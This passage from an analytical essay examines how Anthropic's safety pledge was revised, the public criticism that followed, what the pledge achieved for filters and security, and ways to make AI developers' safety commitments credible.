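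Anthropic answers that every version of the policy allowed revisions. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the early text and many staff statements, including some of his own, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. It is hard to see how outsiders could have known how much to discount the pledge when senior employees were telling them not to.

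In a second post, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. This is slightly too strong, because two promises to delay remain, but both depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic may never have. Chris Painter of METR worries that without a tripwire, which forces a company to stop and decide, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

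The broadest attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center led the effort and the statement gained more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

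The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also include Guillaume Verdon, whom *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) links to the movement for faster AI development. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic should not profit from an unearned reputation for caution, but they are unlikely to agree that it should have kept a promise to pause.

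Anthropic announced the February rewrite in a long post and discussed it with TIME, so the word "quietly" does not fit. It fits March 2025 better, when the company recorded the end of an important commitment in a paragraph of its changelog.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its training delay. According to Ortutay, Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident. Mowshowitz had promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. This delay probably does not qualify, because it affected one run for six weeks and investors responded by buying the shares. But it is longer than any stop the pledge is known to have caused.

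### What the pledge achieved

The pledge stood for 29 months, apparently without forcing a pause. That alone proves little, because a company that promises to stop unless its safeguards are ready can avoid stopping either by always having them ready or by moving the threshold whenever it gets close.

For the first threshold that mattered, the evidence favours the more charitable explanation. Anthropic had its stronger filters and security in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Karnofsky believes the filters would have been less robust without something like the policy, which is the effect on preparation that supporters of binding commitments predict. Researchers prioritised the filters because of the policy, and people across the company who had other work then had to help, for example by handling customers who wanted exemptions and persuading partners to run the same filters.

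The success was incomplete, because the filters were missing from contractors' conversations for most of the first year, as Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The pledge may also deserve less credit than Karnofsky gives it, because some competitors built similar filters. Anthropic sees this as a sign of its influence, but it could equally mean that a company will build such filters without promising to pause.

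The effects on security were more mixed. Karnofsky says the policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and concentrate on a few measures against theft of its models, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. At higher levels, where nobody knew what to build, the pledge produced little except pressure to argue that the models had not reached those levels.

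Karnofsky thinks most of the benefit came from having a public goal that the leadership supported, and little from the threat of a pause. If so, the Roadmap, which carries no such threat, should work nearly as well. Its early results fit either view. Anthropic met its jailbreak goal almost three months early, but it retired the alignment goal after doing less than it had planned.

### What would make a commitment credible

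A commitment is credible if the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. In the example of the unprepared safeguards, waiting leads to a loss of 30 units and releasing to a loss of 20, so the penalty for breaking the commitment has to exceed 10. If the company counts only a tenth of the harm to outsiders, the loss from releasing seems to be only 2 units, and the penalty has to exceed 28.

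Embarrassment may not be enough to hold a developer to its safety pledge. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, and one day after several eminent people called the company unsafe, it raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Investors did not penalize it much, though the loss of trust among safety researchers may still hurt it, especially in recruitment.

A developer could make its promises harder to break by requiring a delay before it loosens them. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day that version takes effect. If any loosening had required 90 days' notice, the company could not have relaxed its security standard the same month it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Changes that make the policy stricter could still take effect immediately.

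How firmly a safety policy binds a company also depends on who can approve changes to it. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its consent. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report, says Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. A promise would bind the company more firmly if the trustees could veto any loosening. Legal penalties would bind it more firmly still, because the company could not waive them.

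Promises about resources are easier to keep and to check than promises about risk. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, and require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither measure would guarantee safety, but an auditor could quickly check whether the company had complied.

A developer that fears binding itself to a mistake could also make firm promises for short periods. It might promise, with no escape clause, that for one year it will not release any model above a given threshold without filters it already knows how to build. Even a year may be long, since AI models' time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the pace METR measured in November. But a promise that expires on a known date lets the company correct its errors without breaking its word.
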